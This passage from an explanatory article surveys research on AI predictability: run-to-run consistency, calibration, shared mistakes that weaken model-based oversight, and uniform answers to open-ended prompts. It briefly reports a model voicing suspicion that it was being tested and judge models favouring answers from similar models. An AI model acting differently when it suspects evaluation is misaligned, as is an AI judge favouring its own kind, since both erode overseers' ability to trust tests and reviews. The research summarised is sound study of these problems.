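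Outcome consistency was low for every model, and newer models did not reliably do better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also explain part of the pattern, because a model's score on a task falls from 1 to 0 when it goes from never solving the task to solving it half the time, and returns to 1 only when it always succeeds.

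The agents chose similar kinds of action in different runs but varied the order. An observer could therefore predict fairly well which tools an agent would use, but not its next step. The team also rewrote each task in five equivalent ways. Many models did worse when only the wording changed, though the latest ones were generally a little better.

Calibration did generally improve in larger and more recent models. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence.

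Even a well-calibrated agent's confidence may not show which tasks it failed, however. An agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and states 80 per cent confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the failures as for the successes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination. They compared every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

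### Mistakes that models share

Variation between runs concerns one model at a time, but if different models make the same mistakes, an observer can also learn a good deal about a new model from older ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Simply counting how often two models agree would give a misleading answer, because two accurate models agree on every question that both get right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that one would expect from unrelated models with the same accuracy:

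similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent of the questions and they will choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so their expected agreement is about 65 per cent. If they agree on 83 per cent instead, that is 18 points above the expected level, out of a possible 35, so their similarity is 0.18/0.35, or about 0.5. Models with unrelated mistakes score 0. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also picks up a shared leaning towards a wrong answer that neither model chooses.

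The team used public results for 130 models on two difficult benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

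When models make the same mistakes, their errors are easier to forecast, but the models are less useful for checking one another. Suppose three models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent of questions, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

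Goel and colleagues also found that models tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. They asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the solutions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model approved 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Across the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

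### Uniform answers to open questions

Good models give similar answers to exam questions because those questions have a correct answer. Their responses to open-ended requests, such as for a slogan or a poem, might vary more. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

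To compare answers, the team used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social-media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen gave the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

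When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues reported a second, smaller cluster of answers that compared time to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence weaker than it looked. The original study's only baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that, because they share a topic, language and style.

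Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61 per cent of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

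The data did not support the second cluster either. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and 3.3 per cent used weaving, while many other images each appeared rarely. Of 750 answers that the critics collected from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the twelve topics they tried.

Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating what people usually say. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

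For predictability, the share of answers that use a river matters more than the similarity scores. Someone who has never used a particular model can usually predict that its metaphor for time will involve a river, but has almost no chance of guessing the whole sentence. The accuracy of the prediction also depends on the request. When the critics asked for startling imagery or told the models to avoid what most language models would produce, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers the critics could classify, although the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

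Neither study of open-ended answers tested whether more capable models are more alike. The evidence that they are comes from Goel and colleagues' exams, where the questions have correct answers for good models to converge on.

### Forecasting success and failure

An observer rarely needs to know every word a model will write. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme, argues for forecasting whether a system will succeed and whether it will be safe. Forecasting every step would be impractical, and often undesirable, because people use these systems partly to get results they couldn't produce themselves. A company that asks a model for an original speech wants to be surprised by the wording, but would like to know beforehand whether the speech will offend anyone.

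The paper illustrates the idea with six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One car's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, so a passenger who looks at the map can predict fairly well whether it will arrive. Another's depends mainly on fog. Two fail in patterns that are much harder to describe. If a car's failures have no pattern, the best forecast is that it will succeed every time, which is wrong for 37.5 per cent of journeys. An average success rate therefore leaves out much of what a passenger needs to know.

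The programme puts predictability ahead of performance. For example, a delivery robot that completes 85 per cent of its trips and fails only in fog can be more useful than one that completes 95 per cent and fails without warning. If a company sends a person whenever it is foggy, it will lose no parcels with the 85 per cent robot, but five in a hundred with the other. This advantage disappears if nobody is available to take over.

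The forecaster can be a person, a statistical formula or another AI model. A team might use a forecaster to send each job to the cheapest model likely to do it correctly, and to withhold jobs that no model is likely to get right. Students who use a chatbot for homework similarly learn from experience which questions it gets wrong. An outside model can be good at forecasting, as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it predicted how changes to a prompt would affect other models' answers.

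Success is easier to forecast for more capable models simply because they succeed more often. If a model succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks, someone who always predicts success is right 95 per cent of the time, but this does not help them predict which tasks will fail. The agents' own confidence is one clue, but on GAIA it did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures as capability increased. As failures become rarer, forecasters also have fewer examples to learn from.

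Forecasts based on tests assume that a model behaves outside the tests as it does in them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that this model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

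### Why the measures disagree

The same improvement can leave one measure unchanged and move others in opposite directions. Imagine two models that answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions many times:

- The older model is always right on 50 questions, always gives the same wrong answer on 40, and on the other 10 is equally likely to give the right answer or a particular wrong one.
- The newer model is always right on 88, always wrong in the same way on 2, and undecided on the same 10.

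| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of someone who always predicts the right answer | 55% | 93% |
| Accuracy of someone with a record of earlier runs | 95% | 95% |
| Average outcome consistency | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The newer model is no more erratic than the older one. Its error-incoherence is six times as high because training removed most of the consistent mistakes but did not affect the questions that the model answers inconsistently. Someone who knows the subject but not the model can now predict its answers much better, while someone who already had a record of its answers can predict them no better than before.

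Hägele et al. and Rabanser et al. agree that, in real models, greater size does not reliably make repeated runs more alike. Their agreement is more convincing because they studied different tasks and used different formulas. Both also allow that the absolute amount of variation could still fall, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer opportunities to vary between right and wrong.

Different models can share mistakes that still change from run to run, so Goel and colleagues' results don't rule out such variation, even though shared mistakes sound more predictable. Suppose two models each give a probability of one half to the correct answer and one half to the same wrong answer, on questions with four options. Each will vary as much as possible between those two answers, yet their similarity is 0.25, well above the 0 of unrelated models. An observer who knows one model can tell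 which mistake the other is likely to make, but not whether it will make that mistake on a given run.

The conflict between better calibration and weak discrimination has a similar explanation. An agent can learn how often it fails without learning to recognise its failures. A manager who sends it a thousand routine jobs can then plan for the mistakes, but a customer with one important job still has to check the result.
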